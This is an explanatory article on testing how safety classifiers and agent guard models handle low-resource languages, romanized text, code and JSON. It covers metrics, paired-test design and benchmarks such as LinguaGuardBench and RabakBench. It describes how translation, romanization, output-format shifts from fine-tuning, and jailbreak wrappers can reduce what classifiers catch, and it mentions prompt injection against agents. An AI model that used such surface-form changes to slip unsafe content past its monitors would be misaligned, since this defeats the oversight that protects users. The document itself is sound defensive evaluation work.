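# How well safety classifiers handle low-resource languages, code and unusual output formats

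## What safety classifiers do and why language and format affect them

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text entering or leaving a language model as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and model-hosting services use safety classifiers to block requests for harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, and to catch answers that contain it. Developers now build most of these classifiers from language models and call them guard models. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

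Developers train and test safety classifiers mostly on English prose. But people also write in Amharic, type Bangla in Latin letters and paste in program code, and software agents send each other structured messages. The language, script or format in which content is expressed is its surface form. A classifier can catch a request in one surface form and miss the same request in another.

### What goes in and what comes out

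An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the model's answer, usually together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer like "about two hundred grams" means little on its own. Classifiers differ in what they return. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that returns one of three severity levels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category such as violence or self-harm. For answers, it also returns whether the main model refused. A streaming version labels each piece of the answer as it appears, so the service can cut it off midway.

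A safety classifier normally bases its label on a score, for example between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be unsafe. The operator picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it is flagged. Whether flagged text leads to a refusal, a human review or a log entry is a separate choice.

A model's score can drop sharply even when it has read the text correctly. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside safety, in which a model had to pick the intent of a voice-assistant request from 59 options. When the request was for the time, the model picked the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Under a threshold of 0.9, only the English request went through automatically. In that set-up, a request with a low score goes to a person, which is slow but harmless.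 With a safety classifier, however, an unsafe text that scores below the threshold usually goes through without anyone reviewing it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, and human labellers have marked 400 of them unsafe. A classifier gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Safe prompts | 60 | 540 | 600 |

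All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column below shows the same classifier, with the same error rates, on a second set of 1,000 prompts, only 40 of which are unsafe.

| Measure | Meaning | 400 unsafe | 40 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of unsafe items that the classifier flags | 300/400 = 0.75 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Miss rate | share of unsafe items that it passes | 100/400 = 0.25 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
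| False-positive rate | share of safe items that it wrongly flags | 60/600 = 0.10 | 96/960 = 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are unsafe | 300/360 = 0.83 | 30/126 = 0.24 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.79 | 0.36 |

F1 falls by more than half although the classifier makes errors at exactly the same rates. The reason is precision: with more safe prompts around, the same 10% false-positive rate yields more false flags for every correct one. Writing *π* for the share of unsafe items, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

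$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + \pi + (1-\pi) f}$$

and *π* belongs to the test set and not to the classifier. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, push this to the extreme. With recall fixed at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.10, F1 goes from 0.842 when half the items are positive to 0.016 when one in a thousand is.

This matters for comparisons between languages because the English and Swahili tests are often different benchmarks. The invented classifier scores an F1 of 0.81 on an English set that is half unsafe and 0.70 on a Swahili set that is one-fifth unsafe, an 11-point difference even though it works equally well in both languages. The share of unsafe items can even reverse a ranking. On a set that is four-fifths unsafe, a classifier that flags every item scores 0.89, higher than the invented classifier's 0.85. *Anomaly Detection* (2021)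 demonstrates a related reversal on toy data, where the harder of two datasets gets the higher F1 once the share of positives changes. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, does not help because both scores still depend on the share of unsafe items, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out.

F1 also leaves out the safe items that the classifier correctly passes. Baygin and colleagues fix the counts at 90 correct flags, 10 misses and 10 false flags. As the number of correctly passed items rises from none to 10,000, F1 stays at 0.90, while the false-positive rate falls from 100% to 0.1%.

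So recall and the false-positive rate are the numbers to ask for, along with the threshold used. Baygin and colleagues compared five thresholds on the same set of scores. At 0.280, recall was 0.95 and the false-positive rate about 19%; at 0.568, recall was 0.78 and the false-positive rate about 4%. The 0.568 threshold had the best F1 of the five, but it was the worst if a miss is counted as twenty times as bad as a false alarm, which is a plausible ratio for safety work.

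Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", works as a coarse threshold of the same kind. It counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On the prompts of Aegis, an English benchmark, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. Qwen Team attributes this to Aegis having a stricter labelling policy than OpenAI's benchmark.

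Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the proportion of harmful items in a test set, but they can differ between sets because one may contain harder cases. A paired test avoids this problem by giving the classifier the same items in two surface forms with the same labels. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between the two forms.

### Low-resource, romanized and code-mixed

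A low-resource language has little digital text and labelled data, however many people speak it. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed definition, though the most common criterion was a lack of data, especially labelled data.

Bangla, also called Bengali, shows why counting speakers is misleading. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) puts its speakers at roughly 250 million, about 3% of the world's population. W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) lists it as the content language of under 0.1% of websites. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, uses a different method and estimates that Bangla accounts for 1.48% of web pages, against 20.08% for English. These two estimates differ so much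 that neither is very reliable on its own, but both are below Bangla's share of speakers.

Raw text may not be the main shortage. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) point to some 30 billion tokens of curated Bangla text and several dedicated models, and call the language "evaluation-poor" rather than data-poor. For safety classifiers, the shortage is specifically of Bangla requests and answers labelled safe or unsafe.

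A script is a writing system, and one language can be written in more than one. Romanized text is written in Latin letters, but its language normally uses another script. People spell romanized Bangla in different ways, so the word for "good" appears as both *bhalo* and *valo*. Code-mixed text combines words from two or more languages, and the term does not refer to program code. "Ami tomorrow office jabo na" (I won't go to the office tomorrow) is both romanized and code-mixed. If the Bangla words were in Bangla script, the sentence would be code-mixed but not romanized.

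### Why the surface form can change the verdict

The most obvious cause is a lack of training examples. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its roughly 1.19 million training samples. Eleven more languages account for most of the others, leaving 5.64%, or about 67,000 samples, for all the rest. For most of the 119, the guard model therefore depends on transfer from other languages. The underlying language model was trained on general text in these languages and represents a threat in Tamil somewhat like a threat in English, so safety training in English partly carries over.

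How well a classifier's ability transfers to other languages depends on the base model and the task. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option of a question. The language and the base model together explained 94% of the variation in accuracy loss outside English, while developers' later changes to the base model explained very little. The models sorted texts by topic about as well in other languages as in English, but lost much more accuracy when judging toxicity, and a safety verdict is mostly this harder kind of judgement.

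A classifier can also transfer poorly between two scripts of the same language. One that Kabir and colleagues trained only on Bangla in its own script scored less than half as well when the same test prompts were romanized.

Another cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into words or word fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose that vocabulary by frequency, from data dominated by Latin script, so common English words get their own tokens while words in other scripts are split into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, counted about ten times as many tokens in Odia as in English for the same content. Hindi, which has plenty of data, still needed more than four times as many as English. A language's script predicted how heavily its text was split better than its resource level did.

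Bhowmik and colleagues report that the Llama 3 tokenizer uses an average of 7.9 tokens per Bangla word, compared with about 1.3 for English. A classifier that uses this tokenizer and accepts up to 512 tokens could process nearly 400 English words but only about 65 Bangla ones, and it would miss anything harmful after that point. With a Mistral tokenizer, the Bangla average is 4.0, so the problem depends on the tokenizer as well as the script.

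It is less clear whether the splitting itself produces wrong verdicts. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on words cut into finer pieces than they normally receive. Performance generally fell, though less in English, and longer inputs alone did not explain the drop. Bhowmik and colleagues found only a weak correlation (*r* = −0.23) between token counts and scores on general benchmarks, and do not claim a causal link. Both results could hold if an unfamiliar split does more harm than a fine one. In that case, the improvised spellings of romanized text would be a bigger problem than Bangla script itself, but neither study tests this.

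When developers lack training examples in a language, they often translate English ones and copy the labels. Qwen Team did this with machine translation into 15 languages. A copied label can be wrong if the translation changes the meaning. For example, if "snow" is slang for cocaine in the English prompt but is translated literally, the classifier trains on a sentence about the weather labelled "unsafe". Translated data also omits harms that are missing from the English source. The Bangla data of Kabir and colleagues has a category for *hundi*, an illegal channel for sending money, which a collection of English prompts is unlikely to include.

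Test sets machine-translated from English can also show a smaller gap between English and other languages than text written by people would. Du and colleagues gave models the same reading and inference questions in a human translation and in one by a language model. The models did better on the machine version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language.

Code and structured formats raise a different difficulty because the harm may lie in what the text does when it runs. Prose about a bomb usually contains the word "bomb", and guard training makes use of this. Qwen Team generated unsafe prompts from lists of keywords and paired some of them with safe look-alikes, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". These pairs keep the classifier from treating "how to make" as suspicious, but they also make the label depend entirely on the noun. Code may have no such noun. For example,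 a program that encrypts each file in a folder and deletes the original uses much the same commands as a backup tool, and the order of the steps and who holds the key make it ransomware. Similarly, a tool call, which is a structured message that a model uses to instruct other software, may send a file to an address, and whether that is office work or data theft depends on whose address it is.

### Why the classifier stays apart from the customer's weights

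Some companies offer fine-tuning as a hosted service. A customer uploads examples, and the service trains a model further on them and runs the tuned model for that customer. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it, whether or not the customer intends this.

If the tuned model also classified its own requests and answers, the customer's data would retrain the classifier too. Self-classification is a weak safeguard even before tuning. Kabir and colleagues calculated that if six language models refused every Bangla prompt they themselves classified as harmful, compliance with harmful requests would fall by only about five percentage points, because the filter would miss most unsafe prompts. A classifier that reads the main model's internal activations would take little compute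 to run, but it would also depend on weights that the customer can change. So the service passes the text to a separate classifier model whose weights the customer can't change. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard works this way, processing each piece of the answer in its own network.

This guarantees that a given text gets the same score before and after tuning, but tuning can change which texts the model produces. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% on English prose and 50% on JSON, a common format for structured data, and that 1% of a model's unsafe answers are in JSON and the rest in English prose. Overall recall is 89.6%. If a customer then tunes the model to answer only in JSON, perhaps only so that its billing software can read the answers, recall drops to 50% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

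## Designing a test that isolates language from everything else

When a classifier's recall is lower on a Swahili benchmark than on an English one, the cause may be harder prompts, stricter labellers or garbled translations. A paired test rules out most of these causes. It also works for other surface forms, such as the romanized Bangla prompts in *BanglaShield* or a tool call rewritten as a shell command.

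### Changing one thing

The tester translates items with trusted labels into the second language and keeps everything else the same, including the names, amounts and file paths in the text, the classifier's instructions and its threshold. The label carries over only if the meaning does, so someone who reads the second language has to compare each pair before the classifier runs. If the tester looks for bad translations only among the surprising verdicts, the others will go unnoticed and the measured gap between languages will shrink artificially.

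Someone testing an output classifier can translate the request, the answer or both, and each choice is a different test. Translating both imitates a Swahili speaker chatting in Swahili, while translating only the request imitates a Swahili speaker whose software agent works in English.

Even a faithful translation doesn't separate the effect of language from that of local setting, since few Koreans would write a request about an American air base. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *ROK-FORTRESS* by writing 670 prompts in four versions each, in English or Korean and with American or Korean details. For example, Groom Lake became the Anheung Test Site. Comparing the English and Korean versions with American details shows the effect of language, and comparing the two English versions shows the effect of setting.

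### Measuring the classifier's own noise

Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to language. Hosted models can return different outputs for identical input, and an extra space can alter the tokens enough to move a borderline item across the threshold. A placebo, a change that should make no difference, measures how often this happens. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used a placebo that added a trailing space to each request and collapsed any double spaces. Across 19 guards, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 12.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Without the placebo, a tester who translated the requests for gpt-oss-120b could have attributed those changes to language.

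Let $v_i$ be the verdict on item *i* in its original form, $v_i^{L}$ the verdict on its translation and $v_i^{P}$ the verdict on its placebo version. With *n* items, the placebo-adjusted flip rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i^{L}\neq v_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i^{P}\neq v_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match.

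The subtraction is only approximate, because an item counts as unchanged if noise flips its verdict and the language flips it back. If noise flips a share *p* of verdicts and language independently flips a share *q*, the adjusted rate is *q*(1 − 2*p*). A true language effect of 10 points would therefore show up as 9.6 for a guard with 2% noise, but as about 7.5 for one as noisy as gpt-oss-120b. The noise rate is also an estimate. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), the same two researchers ran a similar placebo on the same agent steps and got 4.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 2.8% before.

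Translation also rewords a text, and rewording alone can change a verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured this with English paraphrases. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 83% of the items it had first scored between 0.25 and 0.75. It also changed half of its confident unsafe verdicts, but only 0.25% of its confident safe ones. A paired test of languages therefore needs an English paraphrase as a second control, and only flips beyond those caused by paraphrasing can count as an effect of language.

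### Keeping the two errors apart

The flip rate shows that verdicts moved, but not whether they got worse. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide the damage completely. Take the invented classifier from earlier, with 400 unsafe and 600 safe prompts, and give it the same prompts in Swahili:

| | English | English with extra spaces | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts flagged, of 400 | 300 | 301 | 260 |
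| Safe prompts flagged, of 600 | 60 | 59 | 20 |
| Recall | 75% | 75.3% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84.2% | 84% |
| Verdicts that differ from English | – | 20 | 130 |

The classifier misses 140 unsafe prompts in the second language, up from 100 in the first, but its accuracy is 84% in both because it also raises 40 fewer false alarms in the second. F1 falls only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. The flip rate is 13%, which is 11 percentage points above the placebo's 2%.

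The 130 flips exceed the 80 implied by the totals because gained flags offset some of the lost ones. Among the unsafe prompts, 55 lost their flag and 15 gained one, while among the safe prompts, 50 lost a flag and 10 gained one. This pattern suggests that Swahili text mostly gets lower scores, so a lower threshold for Swahili might repair much of the loss. Changing the threshold would not fix the problem if as many flags had appeared as disappeared, because the classifier would then be confusing safe prompts with unsafe ones.

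### How many items the test needs

Recall depends only on the unsafe items, so a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with 40 unsafe ones is a small benchmark for this purpose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error next to every score. For a recall of *r* measured on *n* unsafe items it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 unsafe items and a recall of 80%, the standard error is 4 points and the interval is about 8 points either way, so the true recall could plausibly be 72% or 88%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

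| Unsafe items | 95% interval around a recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±12.4 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

On small sets even these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a classifier catches every unsafe item. If it flags 30 out of 30, the standard error is zero, as if the recall were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the two alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 89% to 100% in that case.

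Pairing makes the estimated difference in recall between languages more precise than either recall on its own, because items that are easy or hard in both languages cancel out. In the invented example, recall fell by 10 points. The interval around that fall is 4.0 points either way with the same 400 unsafe prompts in English and Swahili, but it would be 6.3 points with two unrelated sets of 400.

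Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference *δ*. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it comes to

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{\text{variance of the paired difference}}{\delta^{2}}$$

If translation flips 10% of the verdicts on unsafe items, detecting a net 5-point fall in recall takes about 306 unsafe items, and detecting a 3-point fall takes about 864. Few benchmarks in low-resource languages are that large, so "no significant difference" often means the test was too small.

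All of this assumes that the items are independent. Ten versions of one question about explosives carry much less information than ten different questions, and so do ten translations of one question when a tester pools the results. Miller found that on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large when all translations of a problem were treated as one cluster rather than as independent items. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), handles this by resampling whole clusters. It also corrects for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, a tester who checks ten languages separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent.

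But resampling is unreliable when a test has very few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both resampling and the cluster-adjusted standard error gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly gave intervals with the correct coverage.

### LinguaGuardBench: translating only the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger applied the paired design to guards for software agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to send email or make bank transfers. Before each tool call, the guard reads the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call, then allows or blocks it. Some of the calls it should block come from prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

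Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, takes 1,220 labeled agent steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from a collection introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). The steps come from 589 agent runs that start from only 58 different user requests. The researchers translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and kept every tool call, tool output and label identical. They also reworded the requests in English in six ways, including typos, a terse style and a human paraphrase.

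Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations, with instructions to keep file names, dates and amounts unchanged and to add no hint of urgency or permission. Two models then checked that each translation asked for the same task, and a person read all the German, French and Turkish ones. Neither researcher reads Swahili or Amharic, so for these they relied on the models and on translations back into English. These checks caught four faulty Amharic requests, including one that asked for "lunch or dinner" where the English had "both lunch and dinner". Errors like this matter in a paired test because they can make a correct action look wrong. An agent that booked both meals would be doing more than the Amharic request asked, and a guard would be right to object.

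The table gives the average placebo-adjusted flip rate, in points, for the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters:

| Guards under 13B | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built agent guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect grows as the language gets rarer. Two guards, ShieldAgent and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, account for over 40% of the Amharic total, but the average effect on the other seven still rises, from 1.3 points on French to 3.2 on Amharic. Rewording in English had a much smaller effect, flipping at most 1.4 points more verdicts than the placebo for any general-purpose guard. For ShieldAgent, the most sensitive of the purpose-built guards, rewording flipped 3.5 points more than the placebo, compared with 7.7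 for translation.

Wording had much smaller effects here than in *Guarding the Meaning*, but the two experiments reworded different things. Llama Guard judged the reworded text itself, whereas the agent guards in LinguaGuardBench judged a tool call that stayed the same, as did most of the other evidence they saw. Ordinary input classifiers also judge the text itself, so wording should matter more for them than it did in LinguaGuardBench.

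The type of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly over-blocked. The false-positive rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B, for example, rose by 4.7 points on German and 5.0 on Amharic. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard below 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 points fewer in Amharic. The exceptions include TS-Guard, which has 7.6 billion parameters but over-blocked on three languages, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which barely changed.

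Size may not be the cause, however. In English, the guards between 12 and 30 billion parameters flagged 30–35% of safe steps and caught 98–100% of unsafe ones. A guard that flags so readily is unlikely to lose much recall, since most unsafe steps probably score far above its threshold. A small guard set to flag as readily might also have kept its recall, but the study did not test this.

ShieldAgent's results show why the flip rate should be reported with the two error rates. Translation made its verdicts very unstable, changing 12.1% of them on Swahili, the highest figure in the study. But translation also made it somewhat more accurate. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of the safe steps in English, and this false-positive rate fell by 4 to 8 points in every language the steps were translated into, with no significant loss of recall.

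The frontier models' results barely changed with language. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in either error rate on the three languages tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts in any of the five. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran Gemini with the user's request removed, and on the original wording it returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It evidently decided from the agent's history and the proposed call. This benchmark can therefore be solved without reading the request, so Gemini's perfect score is not evidence of how well it judges Amharic.

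Something similar may explain part of the damage elsewhere. In about 60% of the steps, the English history restates most of the request. TS-Guard and several of the weaker guards flipped more often on these steps, which suggests that they reacted to a mismatch between, for example, a Turkish request and an English account of it. Most of the over-blocking guards flipped more often on the remaining steps, as if they treated a foreign request as suspicious in itself. The researchers had predicted that flips would concentrate where the history did not restate the request. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

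Averages also hide how unevenly the flips were spread across requests. When one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris appeared in Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of its 26 steps to blocking 92%. The published intervals ignore this clustering. They treat the 589 agent runs as independent, although only 58 requests were translated, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that the intervals are probably too narrow. They found a significant shift in recall or false-positive rate in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. With correct intervals, chance alone would produce about 7 or 8, so the overall effect is hard to doubt, but any single shift of a percentage point or two could be noise.

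Amharic is the benchmark's only language in a non-Latin script, so a large effect on Amharic could come from the script, the lack of training data or both. Swahili, which uses Latin letters, had nearly the same flip rate, so verdicts can change without an unfamiliar script. But the errors in Swahili did not shift in a consistent direction, while those in Amharic mostly shifted toward over-blocking.

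The other limit is that LinguaGuardBench varies the language of the request but keeps the content that the guard judges in English. This limit is more serious for anyone who runs an ordinary input or output classifier. When the judged content changes language, the effect can be much bigger. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested an output classifier on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. The classifier's multilingual version missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. With roughly 280 harmful answers per language, sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but without a placebo or paraphrase control, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from language alone.

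### Splitting a gap into its causes

A paired test measures the size of the gap but doesn't show whether the language is hard in general or a few prompts went wrong. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. They studied chat models' own refusals of harmful requests rather than safety classifiers, but the method could be used for both.

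They model the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | the model's general robustness, meaning how reliably it refuses harmful requests |
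| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much more or less robust this model is in language *L* than in English |
| $\beta_i$ | how hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | how much harder the language makes all prompts for all models |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, after allowing for everything else |
| $\alpha_i$ | how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

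Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has robustness 2 and a prompt has difficulty 0 and *α* = 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is *σ*(2), or 88%. If the model is 0.3 less robust in Swahili and Swahili adds 0.2 to every prompt's difficulty, the chance falls to *σ*(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a gap of 3 in Swahili, the chance falls to *σ*(−1.5), or 18%. A low refusal rate in Swahili could come from small losses on many prompts or large losses on a few, and the two problems need different fixes.

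The data alone can't fully separate these terms. Adding 1 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 1 from the gap of every Swahili prompt leaves all predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the language terms to zero for English, chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language, and held the gaps for those prompts close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small.

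The choice of anchors is a weak point. In simulations with a realistic mix of gaps, between 2.5% and 27% of anchors actually had a gap. The share was 60% when half of all prompts were harder in the other languages and none were easier. If translation makes most prompts harder in the same way, the method can wrongly count part of that added difficulty as the normal difficulty of the language.

The main experiment used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten responses from each configuration for each prompt in each language, or 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300, its judgments matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

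In 22 of the 61 configurations, models were less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages, including the low-resource ones. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bangla. The safer responses were seldom just failures to understand the prompt. The researchers put such failures at 2.2% of responses on average, and removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point.

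The count of 22 overstates the evidence somewhat, because configurations of the same model behave alike. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16, nearly the same proportion. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second benchmark, XSafety, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first benchmark. The evidence that some models are least safe in English seems strong, but which models show the pattern depends on the prompts.

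Lee and colleagues similarly found that models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Many of their prompts wrapped the harmful request in a jailbreak, such as a role-play meant to get around refusals. When they removed the wrappers, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. So part of the apparent safety in Korean may come from jailbreaks that were tuned in English and became less effective when translated. A classifier test could have the same problem, and testing requests both with and without the jailbreaks would reveal it.

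Automatic scores of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps *τ*, but some of the largest gaps came from mistranslations. In Bangla, a request to "hot-wire" a car became a request to warm it up, and its gap of 8.2 was the second largest in the data. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible.

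These few mistakes affect a classifier test more than one would expect from the 1% figure. A classifier that allows the request to warm up a car is right, but the test counts a miss because the copied label still marks the request as unsafe. In a set of 100 unsafe items, four such errors can lower the measured recall by 4 points. These errors can occur even when the average translation score is good, so the tester has to read the items, starting with those that look much harder in one language than in the others.

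Large gaps also occurred without translation errors. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a possible cultural cause in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. These prompts may have seemed less threatening, or foreign, to readers of the other language.

The formula also gives each prompt a single value of *α* for all languages, which may not hold. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate item response models for 11 languages, using 102 language models' answers to translated maths problems. They then compared the problem rankings across languages. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was about 0.54 for difficulty but only about 0.18 for how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. If safety prompts behave the same way, some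 of what Zhang and colleagues count as a prompt-specific gap may be a change in *α*.

To use the method on safety classifiers, a tester would replace "the model responds safely" with "the classifier gives the correct verdict". The tester would need to fit safe and unsafe items separately, because a classifier that flags everything would look perfectly robust on unsafe items alone. The method also requires results from many classifiers, since the evidence that a prompt is unusually hard in Swahili is that many of them fail on it. Someone testing a single classifier can't estimate these terms reliably, and would do better to use the paired test and have a native speaker read the items whose verdicts changed.

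## Testing low-resource languages

A paired test needs the same items in two languages, and for most languages nobody has published a suitable set. A tester can translate an English set, adapt one to local circumstances or have native speakers write new items. Published benchmarks usually mix these methods. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Two consist entirely of translations from English, eight entirely of text by native speakers, and two of model-generated text. The other 25 are hybrids.

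### Translated sets

Translating an English test set is cheap and produces matching prompts in both languages. These pairs show whether a classifier that catches a request in English also catches it in Swahili, but not how it handles harms missing from the English set. For example, IndoSafety, one of the benchmarks in the review, has seven risk categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. A set translated from English would not test whether a classifier catches these harms.

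A second translated test set can share the first one's gaps if both started in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that one guard model scored 86.1 on each of two multilingual tests, and calls the match reassuring. The match makes a fluke in one of them less likely, because the two sets were translated separately from different English sources, but it doesn't rule out gaps they share.

Labels become wrong when translation changes how harmful a text is. Some of these changes are accidents, like the mistranslated request to hot-wire a car. Others are systematic, because language models trained to avoid harmful text soften it when they translate. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content for SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, and altered some of the unsafe answers, so the researchers switched to a commercial translation service. Softened text keeps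 its "unsafe" label, and these errors all lower the measured recall, so a bigger test doesn't correct them.

Translation errors can be very common before anyone edits the text. LinguaSafe, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a mix of translated, adapted and native prompts in 12 languages, started with a translation error rate of 71% in Bangla and 36% in Malay. After a language model and human editors reworked the text, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

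Translation can also distort labels when researchers use it to let people label text they can't read. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) used GPT-5 to translate model answers into Korean, and annotators labelled the translations. Qwen's guard model agreed with the annotators on all 50 Korean answers, 43 of 50 in Bangla, 43 of 50 in Telugu and 35 of 50 in Swahili. Some of the 15 disagreements in Swahili are probably the guard's mistakes, but in others GPT-5 may have changed the answer's meaning. With only 50 answers, the 95% interval for the 70% agreement in Swahili is also about 13 percentage points either way.

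### Adapted sets

Adaptation can be superficial. Mustafa and Wu mention CultureGuard, whose developers replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the Western harm categories.

For *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues collected forum comments in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and rewrote some of them as instructions to a chatbot. They also had language models search for prompts that five existing classifiers misjudged. The resulting benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 Singlish items and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. To keep the translations as harsh as the originals, the researchers gave the translating model examples that language professionals had agreed on over three rounds.

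This design captures local abuse and still allows a paired comparison. According to Mustafa and Wu, WildGuard, a guard model trained on English, scored an F1 of 78.9 (out of 100) on Singlish and 2.3 on Tamil. The items are the same in both languages, so harder content can't explain the drop. Even the Singlish score is below the roughly 87 that a classifier would get by flagging everything, because 76.6% of the items are unsafe.

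Three language models voted on the labels. Chua and colleagues chose these models by comparing six models with six human annotators on 50 examples. The three models' agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.68 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the vote is wrong, the same wrong label is used in all four languages, which distorts the score in each language but has a limited effect on comparisons between them.

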